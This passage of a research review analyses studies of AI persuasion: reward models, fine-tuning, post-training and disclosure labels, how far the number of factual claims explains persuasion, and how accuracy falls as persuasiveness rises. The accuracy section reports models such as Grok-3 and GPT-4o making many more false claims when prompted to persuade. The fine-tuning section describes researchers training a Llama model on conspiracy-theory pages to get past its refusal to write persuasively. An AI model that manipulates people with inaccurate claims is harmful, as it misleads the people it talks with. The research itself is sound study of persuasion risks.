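The gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already post-trained. The reward model made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 pp, on top of a starting effect of 9.8 pp.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent answers, which would leave the reward model little to choose from. Suppose the persuasive effects of a model's candidate replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The best of 12 random draws lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect reward model would add about 1.6 pp. If the candidates are nearly identical and the standard deviation is only 0.2 pp, the gain falls to about 0.3 pp. Generating more candidates hardly helps, because the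 best of 20 lies on average only 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A real reward model also misjudges some replies, so it would achieve only part of these gains.

In the third experiment, the two models that started highest gained the most. GPT-4.5 rose from 10.51 to 11.78 pp and the newer GPT-4o from 11.76 to 12.74 pp, while the older GPT-4o, which started at 8.62 pp, gained only 0.27 pp. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that commercial models were already so persuasive that they had little room to improve.

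The researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound on how much reward models can increase persuasiveness. The prompt stayed fixed throughout each conversation, so all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies, such as citing statistics or telling a story, might select more persuasive replies because the candidates would vary more.

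### A conflicting result on fine-tuning

The October 2026 study by Dalmiere and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning on persuasive material helped, and a method based on comparing replies added nothing. The experiment was much smaller and involved no conversation. Its 835 participants, all American adults, each read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny.

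The persuasive texts came from GPT-4 and from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained further than the one before. The researchers started with a version already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that moved readers more. A control group read neutral texts.

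Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's rating scale (not percentage points), a statistically significant difference of 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation raised the average only to 0.185, which is not a significant gain. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones.

The fine-tuning result conflicts with the null result in the *Science* study, but the two studies used different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with models trained for ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model just trained on conspiracy websites, which may well have made it worse at arguing. Some or all of the gain from persuasive fine-tuning could therefore be a recovery of lost ability. The experiment can't show how much was recovery, because it didn't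 include persuasive fine-tuning applied directly to the original model. The studies also used different training examples, with written arguments in one and conversations in the other.

The null result for preference optimisation is weak evidence against the method. With about 175 people per group, the study could have missed a gain of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the preference pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so there may have been little left to learn.

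The GPT-4 result is a reason for caution about the whole study. GPT-4's personalised texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is surprising because a static message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp in the much larger *Science* experiments. The study's supplementary regression does put GPT-4 ahead of the neutral texts, by 0.127 for people with typical starting views, but this is hard to reconcile with the raw averages of 0.055 and 0.056. The study was also not preregistered.

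### Two releases of GPT-4o

The largest gain from post-training in the *Science* study came from OpenAI's own work on GPT-4o. The third experiment included the August 2024 and March 2025 releases, which Hackenburg and colleagues assume are the same size and differ only in post-training. Used as OpenAI released them, the older model moved people by 8.62 pp and the newer one by 11.76 pp.

The researchers estimate a gap of 3.50 pp between the two releases, averaged over conversations with and without their reward model. Without the reward model, the gap is 3.15 pp. One of the study's best-known claims is that the gap is larger than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute, which is 3.19 pp. That is true of the 3.50 pp estimate but not quite of the 3.15 pp one, so it is safer to say that the gap and the predicted gain are about equal.

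The slopes for model size also convert gains from other methods into equivalent increases in compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds *s* percentage points, a gain of *g* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*g*/*s*). A gain of 3.50 points is therefore equivalent to using about 160 times the compute, based on the slope across all models (1.59), or about 80 times, based on the slope for chat-tuned models (1.83).

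| Change | Gain (pp) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Information prompt instead of plain prompt | 2.29 | 18 to 28 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 19 to 29 times |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older, as released | 3.15 | 53 to 96 times |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older, all conditions | 3.50 | 82 to 159 times |

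These comparisons are rough. The ranges reflect only the choice between two slopes, and each slope is uncertain. The confidence interval for the slope across all models runs from 1.07 to 2.13, which widens the last row to about 45 to 1,900 times. The conversion doesn't work for developer post-trained models, because size explains so little of their persuasiveness. Their slope of 0.32 would give a multiple of almost a hundred billion.

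The conversion also extends the trend line far beyond the data. Training a model with 80 to 160 times GPT-4o's estimated compute would take 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations, about 7 to 13 times the estimate for Grok-3, the largest model in the study. Nobody has tested whether persuasiveness keeps rising at the same rate up to that scale.

The two releases may also differ in more than post-training, since OpenAI doesn't publish how it makes its models. Their gap is the largest of this kind in the study, and another pair of releases could show no gap, or a newer model that persuades less. The comparison shows that post-training can change persuasiveness as much as a very large increase in model size, but not that it usually has so large an effect, or that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

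### Using every lever at once

A campaign could use these methods together. To estimate the effect of doing so, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training would be. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those participants' views had shifted. Each conversation's prediction came from a version of the statistical model fitted without that conversation, so that chance results would not inflate the estimate.

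These conversations moved people by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. Most of this gain doesn't require special training. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o reached 15.5 and 15.4 pp with the information prompt, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model and personalisation. Someone with access to either model could get close to the study's maximum by asking it for facts and evidence.

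## Whether the number of factual claims explains persuasion

The most persuasive of the eight prompts in the *Science* study told the model to present facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues think that prompts, reward models and developers' post-training make a model more persuasive largely by increasing the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in each conversation. If so, language models beat human persuaders because they know a great deal and write quickly, rather than because they understand their listeners especially well. Researchers have tested this account by comparing prompts, by slowing a model down to human speed, and by forbidding a model to use facts.

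### Claims and persuasion across prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues first compared the eight prompts. Their three experiments produced four sets of conversations, and for each prompt in each set they calculated the average number of claims the model made per conversation and the listeners' average final agreement. They then fitted a line through these 32 pairs of averages, allowing each set its own baseline. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.99).

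The researchers have a fairly precise estimate of the slope, which is how much persuasion rises per claim, but they know very little about the correlation, which is how closely the prompts follow that line. The interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the number of claims could explain nearly all of the differences between prompts or almost none.

Software assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts must have caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. This doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because the information prompt contains several instructions. The prompt, reprinted in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tells the model to lead with the most compelling evidence, use analogies, answer common misconceptions, focus on things the listener probably hasn't heard, and build a logical case. Any of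 these could persuade people, and most of them also produce more claims.

Applying the slope elsewhere in the same study is one way to check this account. If the number of factual claims explains persuasion, an extra claim should add about 0.30 percentage points wherever it comes from.

| Comparison | Extra claims per conversation | Gain predicted at 0.30 pp per claim | Gain observed (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
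| 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, against the average | 16.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Reward model, open models | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models (third experiment) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The prediction for the 500 conversations is roughly right, but the prediction for the reward model is not. Hackenburg and colleagues correctly point out that the reward model added more claims where it increased persuasion more. But to account for the gains, each extra claim would have to add at least 2 percentage points of persuasion, about seven times the estimated slope. Early claims may persuade more than later ones, which would explain some of the gap. More probably, the reward model picked better replies, which also contained slightly more claims.

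The researchers' broadest estimate covers all the randomised conditions together (model, prompt, personalisation and post-training). They trained a statistical model to predict how many claims each condition would produce, then measured how much these predictions helped to explain people's final opinions. As an invented example, suppose starting opinions alone explain 50% of the variation in final opinions, adding the predicted number of claims raises this to 51.1%, and adding the best available prediction of each condition's effect raises it to 52.5%. The predicted number of claims then accounts for 1.1 of the 2.5 percentage points that the conditions can explain, or 44%.

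Hackenburg and colleagues report that the number of factual claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among developer post-trained models. The differences between conditions are small next to the differences between people. Both figures also rest on association. A newer GPT-4o makes more claims than an older one, but it surely differs in other ways that affect persuasion, and this method can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of anything that varies with it.

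### A model held to human length and speed

Stronger evidence comes from the study of expert human persuaders by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Its four preregistered experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Software randomly assigned each participant on arrival to a language model arguing for a policy, a human arguing for it, or a model chatting about something non-political.

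The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and 87 people who made it through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 19 were professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues for about eight hours each. Forty-three of the debaters later came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the model would have written in their place at any point.

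The online workers moved people by 4.7 pp, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. After coaching, the debaters reached 9.7 pp, though the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models moved people more than any of these groups did, by 4.1 to 8.2 pp.

The researchers suspected that the models won because they could write so much so fast. To test this, they held some models to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. The delay was easy to set, since software could hold each reply back. The length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. So the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

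target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If a model has averaged 61 words halfway through, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which brings the final average back to 51. The constrained models averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' actual average.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before each reply | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to the unconstrained models (pp) |
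|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Constrained models | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained models | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The effects in this table are differences between persuaders in the same experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%. The table's figures for debaters are calculated from that increase.

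When the models had to write at human length and speed, they lost their lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted about as many turns (6.4 instead of 6.5), so the models weren't losing people's attention early. This experiment shows that something about the volume or pace of the models' writing produces their advantage.

This experiment doesn't show that the number of claims explains persuasion, because the constraint changed three things at once. It cut the words by about four fifths, added a minute and a half of waiting before every reply, and reduced the claims by two thirds. A 55-word reply has to drop most of what a 294-word reply has room for, such as answering everything the listener said, explaining why a statistic matters and giving an example. An instant reply may also seem more competent than one that takes 92 seconds. The experiment did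 not include conditions that would separate these explanations, such as short instant replies or long replies with few facts.

The constrained models also packed their claims more densely, making roughly one every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unconstrained models. Persuasion was therefore associated with the total number of claims in a conversation, and higher density did not make up for having fewer.

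Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also had people rate their conversation partner. Under the constraint, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell by about 11.8 points on 100-point scales. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell about half as much, and people rated the models 7.5 points more human. These results fit the view that people missed the information more than the warmth. They fit almost as well with the view that people missed the explanations, because someone who gets an argument with less explanation will also say they learned less.

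The researchers compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 human and AI conditions from their first two experiments. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in effects (R² = 0.89). The fit was as good among the human groups alone (R² = 0.89) and the AI conditions alone (R² = 0.90). When the researchers included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, claims predicted persuasion better than words did.

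An R² of 0.89 falls short of proof because it comes from a few points, each an average over hundreds of conversations that hides the variation between individuals. The human fit depends on four groups, and four unrelated points would line up that well about one time in 17. The groups also differ in more than the number of claims they make. A world-champion debater knows more facts than a random online worker and is also better at choosing which one to use.

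The number of claims can account for most of the gap in persuasion between ordinary models and people. It explains less well why the constrained models persuaded no better than the coached debaters, even though they made about twelve claims to the debaters' five. In a regression on the full sample, people persuaded 1.4 pp more than models that made the same number of claims, although the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Without the constrained models, people persuaded 0.9 pp less, a difference also indistinguishable from zero.

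The experiment also suggests that each additional claim adds less persuasion than the one before. At 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the models' persuasive effect by 7.5 pp, but it fell by 4.2 pp. If the whole drop came from making fewer claims, and persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds about 2.6 pp. The thirteenth claim would then add 0.30 pp and the thirty-eighth about 0.10 pp.

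Part of the humans' disadvantage came from the platform, which blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text and did not let persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers would be faster than the ones in this study, and might close some of the gap without arguing any better.

### Models that may not use facts

A more direct test is to take the facts away. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) did this during real elections. An earlier version, described in the journal's *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, covered only the United States. More than 2,000 people talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and 500 more discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Preferences between the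 candidates shifted by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained a month later.

The model was more persuasive in conversations where it was polite and argued from facts. One referee objected that observing which strategies a model used gives only correlational evidence, and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The published paper includes experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which the researchers stopped the model from using factual claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report in *Just the Facts* that this "dramatically reduced" its persuasiveness.

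*Just the Facts* applies the same test to conspiracy theories and examines the parts of the model's approach in more detail. In its first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. In the baseline version of the conversation, the model argued with reasons and evidence. Each other version changed one feature of the baseline.

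| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 |
| Model told to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

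Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. Some of its 3.8-point effect may not be persuasion, because in a second experiment people who only chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

Facts matter a great deal in these conversations, and the version with short replies gives some evidence on whether their number matters too. It used about half as many words as the baseline (588 instead of 1,226 per conversation) and about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), yet belief fell slightly further. Costello and colleagues estimate that the short version did 2.7 points better, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. If each claim were worth 0.30 pp, losing 8.5 claims would have made it 2.6 points worse, which is outside that interval. The flattening curve from the study of expert persuaders predicts a loss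 of about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the interval.

Both predictions use a slope estimated from arguments about British policy, and beliefs about whether the moon landing happened may respond differently. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that every additional claim adds the same amount of persuasion. Claims could still matter a lot up to a dozen or two and very little after that. Costello and colleagues caution that most versions of their experiment had only about 130 people, so it could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the baseline effect.

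Even the short replies averaged nearly 200 words per message, across three messages per conversation. That is several times what the constrained models in the expert study could write. The replies also arrived without a delay. If the delay caused part of the loss of persuasiveness in the expert study, one would expect this pattern.

The version without evidence is also a flawed test of volume, because the instruction removed reasoning and counterargument along with the facts. In their place, the model told more stories, used more analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello and colleagues accept that their prompt removed several features at once and that "facts" here refers to all of them.

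Their analysis of the conversations nonetheless suggests that evidence, rather than charm, persuaded people. A language model rated the opening message of each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families. Belief fell further when the persuading model rebutted the person's specific claims or cited sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no detectable relationship with the change in belief. When told to be brief, the persuading model kept most of its rebuttals and cut much of the rapport, which may explain why brevity did not make it less persuasive.

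In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This again suggests that much of the persuasion comes from a modest amount of relevant evidence.

These studies cover different countries and very different topics, from flat taxes to the moon landing, and all of them find that evidence is important. They aren't fully independent, because David Rand is an author of the *Science* study, the voter study and *Just the Facts*.

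### The same chatbot with half the effect

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran a different kind of test in July 2026, though they designed it to study disclosure rules. They gave the information prompt to a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, and had it argue with 1,500 British adults about 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a label saying the chatbot was an AI. A third group saw the label, learned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and could read the instructions.

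Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The chatbot's server had no data on which group a person was in, and its messages were equally long in all three groups. People who saw the full disclosure exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot, so they are unlikely to have seen fewer factual claims. They reported arguing back in their heads more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

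The number of claims therefore cannot fully explain persuasion. How people interpret the claims also matters, since knowing the speaker's motive halved the claims' influence.

The same study is also one of the few sources on how many factual claims newer models make. Using the *Science* team's fact-checking method, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message. That is about 2.9 times the 0.70 per message they cite from the *Science* study.

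The comparison overstates the change. The 0.70 is an average over all eight prompts and every model, including tiny ones, while the newer model always had the prompt that produces the most claims. In the *Science* study, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt. If its conversations had the usual seven or so messages, it made over three claims per message, more than the newer model did. The 12.6-point shift also can't show how much the extra claims added to persuasion, because the study that measured it used issues on which people had proved easy to persuade and had no group that skipped the persuasive chat.

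### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list three ways the number of claims could affect persuasion, but say that their data don't distinguish between them.

The effects of claims might add up, because each fact in favour of a policy gives people another small reason to support it. A person weighing evidence should respond this way if the facts are relevant and don't repeat each other. In practice they do repeat, and a third statistic about late trains adds little to the first two. This repetition would produce the flattening curve.

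Or a long list might raise the chance of including the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If each claim has a 5% chance of convincing that person, a conversation with 12 claims has a 46% chance, and one with 37 claims has an 85% chance. Here too the gains shrink, because later claims have no effect on people whom an earlier one has already convinced. This explanation would fit the results for short replies if a model that must be brief drops its weakest claims first. It fits less well with the small gain from personalisation, which suggests that people differ little in which arguments persuade them.

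The third possibility is that people treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim, because someone who can cite fifteen studies seems to know the subject. Padding would then work almost as well as substance. The disclosure experiment fits this explanation quite well, since a long list is a much weaker sign of a strong case when the speaker has been told to persuade. But the result would also fit people who weigh every fact, since they would discount a selection they knew was one-sided.

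How much false claims matter depends heavily on which explanation is right, because a reader who notices only the length of the list has no reason to care whether its claims are true. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some people a dozen claims that had already proved persuasive, and others the same dozen mixed with twenty-five weak ones. If claims add up, the longer list should do slightly better, and if people go by length, it should do much better. If one good argument is enough, the two lists should do about equally well. Costello and colleagues suspect that the right counterevidence matters more than the volume of facts, and call for experiments that vary the amount and the selection of evidence separately.

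Earlier work traced part of a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders to its style, specifically its use of maximisers, words such as "absolutely" or "completely" that signal conviction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not reproduce this finding. Their models used fewer maximisers than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for maximisers did not shrink the models' lead.

Long, fast replies might also persuade by leaving people no time to think of objections. Opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the models' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the models had kept a larger share of their initial effect at the follow-up five to ten months later. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because so little of either effect remained.

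### Opinions and actions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's stated opinions. Campaigns also want people to sign, donate, turn up and vote, and the link between facts and persuasion appears to be weaker for these actions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which models persuaded people to sign petitions and donate money. The effects on opinions and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

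A possible reason is that attitudes and actions depend on different beliefs. A dozen statistics about flooding might convince someone that the government should spend more on flood defences. To sign a petition, they also have to believe that their signature will achieve something, and statistics about flooding aren't evidence of that. The information that increased action in the earlier study was concrete facts about what one person's contribution would accomplish.

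Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used that strategy in their last experiment, which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model persuaded more people to donate (by 6.0 percentage points), and its donors gave larger amounts.

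This shows that the models' lead extends to a small real payment. It doesn't test whether more facts raise more money, because every conversation with the model used the same strategy. Participants' ratings afterwards suggest other causes. They scored the model higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, by the widest margin on helping them plan how to act and on moving them from small commitments to larger ones, though the model had been told only to give facts about impact. But, as the researchers acknowledge, people who have just given away part of their bonus may rate the conversation highly on everything. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable.

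## How accuracy falls when persuasiveness rises

A model that persuades by making many factual claims could leave people better or worse informed, depending on how many of the claims are true. In the *Science* study, 81% of claims were rated accurate, and the average accuracy score was 77 out of 100. But accuracy varied widely between models and prompts, and the most persuasive ones tended to have the lowest share of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "troubling potential tradeoff".

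### What each lever did to accuracy

The table below shows each lever's gain in persuasion and the change in the accuracy share. The last column divides the loss of accuracy by the gain in persuasion. The rows for the information prompt compare it with the average of the other seven prompts in the third experiment.

| Change | Persuasion gain (pp) | Change in accuracy share (points) | Accuracy points lost per pp gained |
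|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (August 2024) | +1.85 | −5.11 | 2.8 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 | +5.02 | −9.85 | 2.0 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.53 | −16.18 | 4.6 |
| Information prompt, Grok-3 | +2.81 | −28.35 | 10.1 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 | 3.6 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 | 1.0 |
| Reward model, commercial models (third experiment) | +0.80 | −0.30 (may be zero) | 0.4 |
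| Fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (may be zero) | +4.89 | – |
| Most persuasive combination instead of average | +6.5 | −13.7 | 2.1 |

The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56%. The August 2024 GPT-4o's share fell by only 5 points, but the prompt also increased its persuasiveness the least. Grok-3's share fell from 73% to 45%.

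These drops don't depend on the cutoff at 50. On the full scale from 0 to 100, the information prompt lowered the average score by 15 points for the newer GPT-4o, 9 for GPT-4.5, 5 for the older GPT-4o and 23 for Grok-3.

The last column shows that the accuracy lost per percentage point of persuasion varies widely. Grok-3 lost about ten points of accuracy for each percentage point of persuasion, while the open models lost about one when a reward model chose their replies. Even with the same prompt, GPT-4.5 lost 4.0 points per percentage point in the second experiment and 2.0 in the third.

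According to the study's abstract, the prompting and post-training methods that raised persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy (interval −1.08 to 0.47 points). But that interval includes the loss of about 0.8 points expected if they had lost accuracy at the same rate as the open models. The gain in persuasion was too small for the experiment to show whether accuracy fell too.

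The newer GPT-4o release was 12.53 points less accurate than the older one on average. The gap was 22 points with the information prompt and 11 points with the other seven prompts, so the newer release's post-training and the information prompt together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The last row of the table comes from the analysis that picked out the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the models made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations and that 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. The journal manuscript gives 22.5 claims and 30.0% for the most persuasive group. The 16.0% is lower than the 19% that the overall accuracy of 81% implies, probably because the analysis leaves out the first experiment's conversations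 on ten issues, where most of the small and error-prone models appeared.

### More true claims and more false ones

The information prompt made every commercial model produce more true claims and more false ones, so a lower accuracy share doesn't mean that people heard fewer true claims. Multiplying the number of claims by the accuracy share gives a rough count of the true ones, and subtracting that from the total gives the false ones. The table below counts a claim as true if the fact-checker scored it above 50. The first four rows compare the information prompt with the other seven prompts in the third experiment, and the last row compares the most persuasive combination with the average condition.

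| Model | Claims per conversation | True claims | False claims | Accuracy of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 2.6 → 9.2 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 6.8 → 16.1 | 1.5 → 6.2 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 7.4 → 17.3 | 2.0 → 10.5 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.5 → 15.8 | 3.5 → 19.4 | 28% |
| Most persuasive combination | 5.6 → 22.1 | 4.7 → 15.5 | 0.9 → 6.6 | 66% |

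The last column shows the share of added claims that were true. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made 18.4 more claims per conversation, and 9.9 of them (54%) were true, compared with 78% of its other claims. For the most persuasive combination, 10.8 of the 16.5 added claims were true, or about two thirds.

People who talked with the information-prompted GPT-4o heard more than twice as many true claims as people whose model had another prompt, but about five times as many false ones. In the most persuasive combination, true claims roughly tripled and false claims rose about sevenfold. People also felt they had learned more, even from the least accurate model. Among people who talked with Grok-3, agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" rose from 66 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the model had the information prompt.

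These figures are approximate for three reasons, of which rounding matters least. The figures for the most persuasive combination are published to one decimal place, so rounding can shift its 66% by less than half a point.

Averaging matters more, because the accuracy share is an average over conversations. Multiplying it by the average number of claims is exact only if conversations with many claims are as accurate as those with few. Suppose that half of the newer GPT-4o's conversations had 16 claims and were 70% accurate, and the other half had 40 claims and were 54% accurate. The average share would still be 62%, but the model would have made about one true claim fewer per conversation than the multiplication gives. The added claims would then be about 49% accurate instead of 54%, so the data only allow an estimate of "roughly half."

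The third reason is that the calculation assumes the prompt added new claims without changing the model's usual ones, when it may have changed all of them. The last column shows how accurate the added claims would have to be to explain the drop if the usual ones stayed the same.

### Cases that break the pattern

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations is the clearest exception. It raised the two Llama models' share of accurate claims by 4.89 points (interval 3.99 to 5.80), even though they made slightly more claims (0.42 more per conversation). It produced little or no gain in persuasion.

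The extra claims alone can't explain the improvement. Conversations in that experiment contained about five claims on average. If three quarters of those were accurate, adding 0.42 accurate claims would raise the accurate share by only about 2 percentage points. So fine-tuning must also have improved the other claims, possibly because the Llama models were imitating a more accurate model. The training examples came from the first experiment, where the August 2024 GPT-4o held more than half of the conversations, and its claims were more accurate than those of the smaller Llama model.

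The reward model and fine-tuning can also be combined. If their effects on accuracy are additive, a Llama model with both would be about 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither. It would also be 2 to 3 pp more persuasive.

Model size is another exception. Among the chat-tuned models, larger models were reliably more accurate, and they were also more persuasive, by 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Larger models recall more facts, which would help with both.

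Among the commercial models, larger models were not consistently more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about the same rate as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took roughly 280 times less compute to train. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years before GPT-4.5, had an accuracy share about 13 points higher, even though GPT-4.5 took about 80 times as much compute by the study's estimates. The comparison between the two OpenAI models still fits the persuasion–accuracy trade-off, because GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-3.5, at 11.4 pp compared with 8.4.

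That gap may be a different size in other experiments. GPT-4.5 scored higher in the third experiment than in the second. The August 2024 GPT-4o also scored higher, by about 7 points with the seven other prompts, so something other than GPT-4.5 probably changed. The gap was measured only once because GPT-3.5 took part only in the second experiment.

Grok-3 doesn't fit the trade-off. With the information prompt, it had the lowest share of accurate claims of any commercial model but was much less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. With the seven other prompts, it was 16 points less accurate than the August 2024 GPT-4o but only 0.5 pp more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

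Grok-3's results also don't fit the idea that the number of claims explains persuasion. With the information prompt, it made 24 more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims should have added about 7 pp of persuasion, but the actual difference was 1.4 pp. Even on the flattening curve, where each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 pp, the difference should have been about 4.4 pp.

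Among the three OpenAI models in the third experiment, the older GPT-4o was the most accurate and least persuasive, the newer GPT-4o was the least accurate and most persuasive, and GPT-4.5 was between them on both. This order fits the trade-off, but three models would line up this way by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. There is stronger evidence that instructing a model to make many more claims reduces its accuracy, because the researchers assigned prompts at random and accuracy fell for every commercial model in the experiment.

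### Running out of reliable facts

The UK AI Security Institute has suggested that models run out of reliable facts. If a model arguing for rail nationalisation needs three facts, it can use ones that appeared thousands of times in its training data. If it needs thirty, it has to use facts it saw only a few times, and is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong figure.

If this explanation is right, the more claims a prompt adds, the less accurate those claims should be. The published figures fit this prediction. In the third experiment, the information prompt added 8 claims to the older GPT-4o's conversations at 83% accuracy, 14 to GPT-4.5's at 66%, 18 to the newer GPT-4o's at 54% and 22 to Grok-3's at 28%. Four models would fall into exactly this order by chance one time in 24. The pattern also holds in the second experiment, where the prompt added 9 claims to the older GPT-4o's conversations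 at 71% accuracy and 13 to GPT-4.5's at 47%.

The two GPT-4o releases show that this can't be the whole explanation. If they differ only in post-training, as the researchers assume, both learned nearly the same facts in pre-training and should run out of facts to cite at about the same point. With the information prompt, the older release made 10.9 claims per conversation and was 84% accurate. With the other prompts, the newer release made fewer claims, 9.4, and was 78% accurate.

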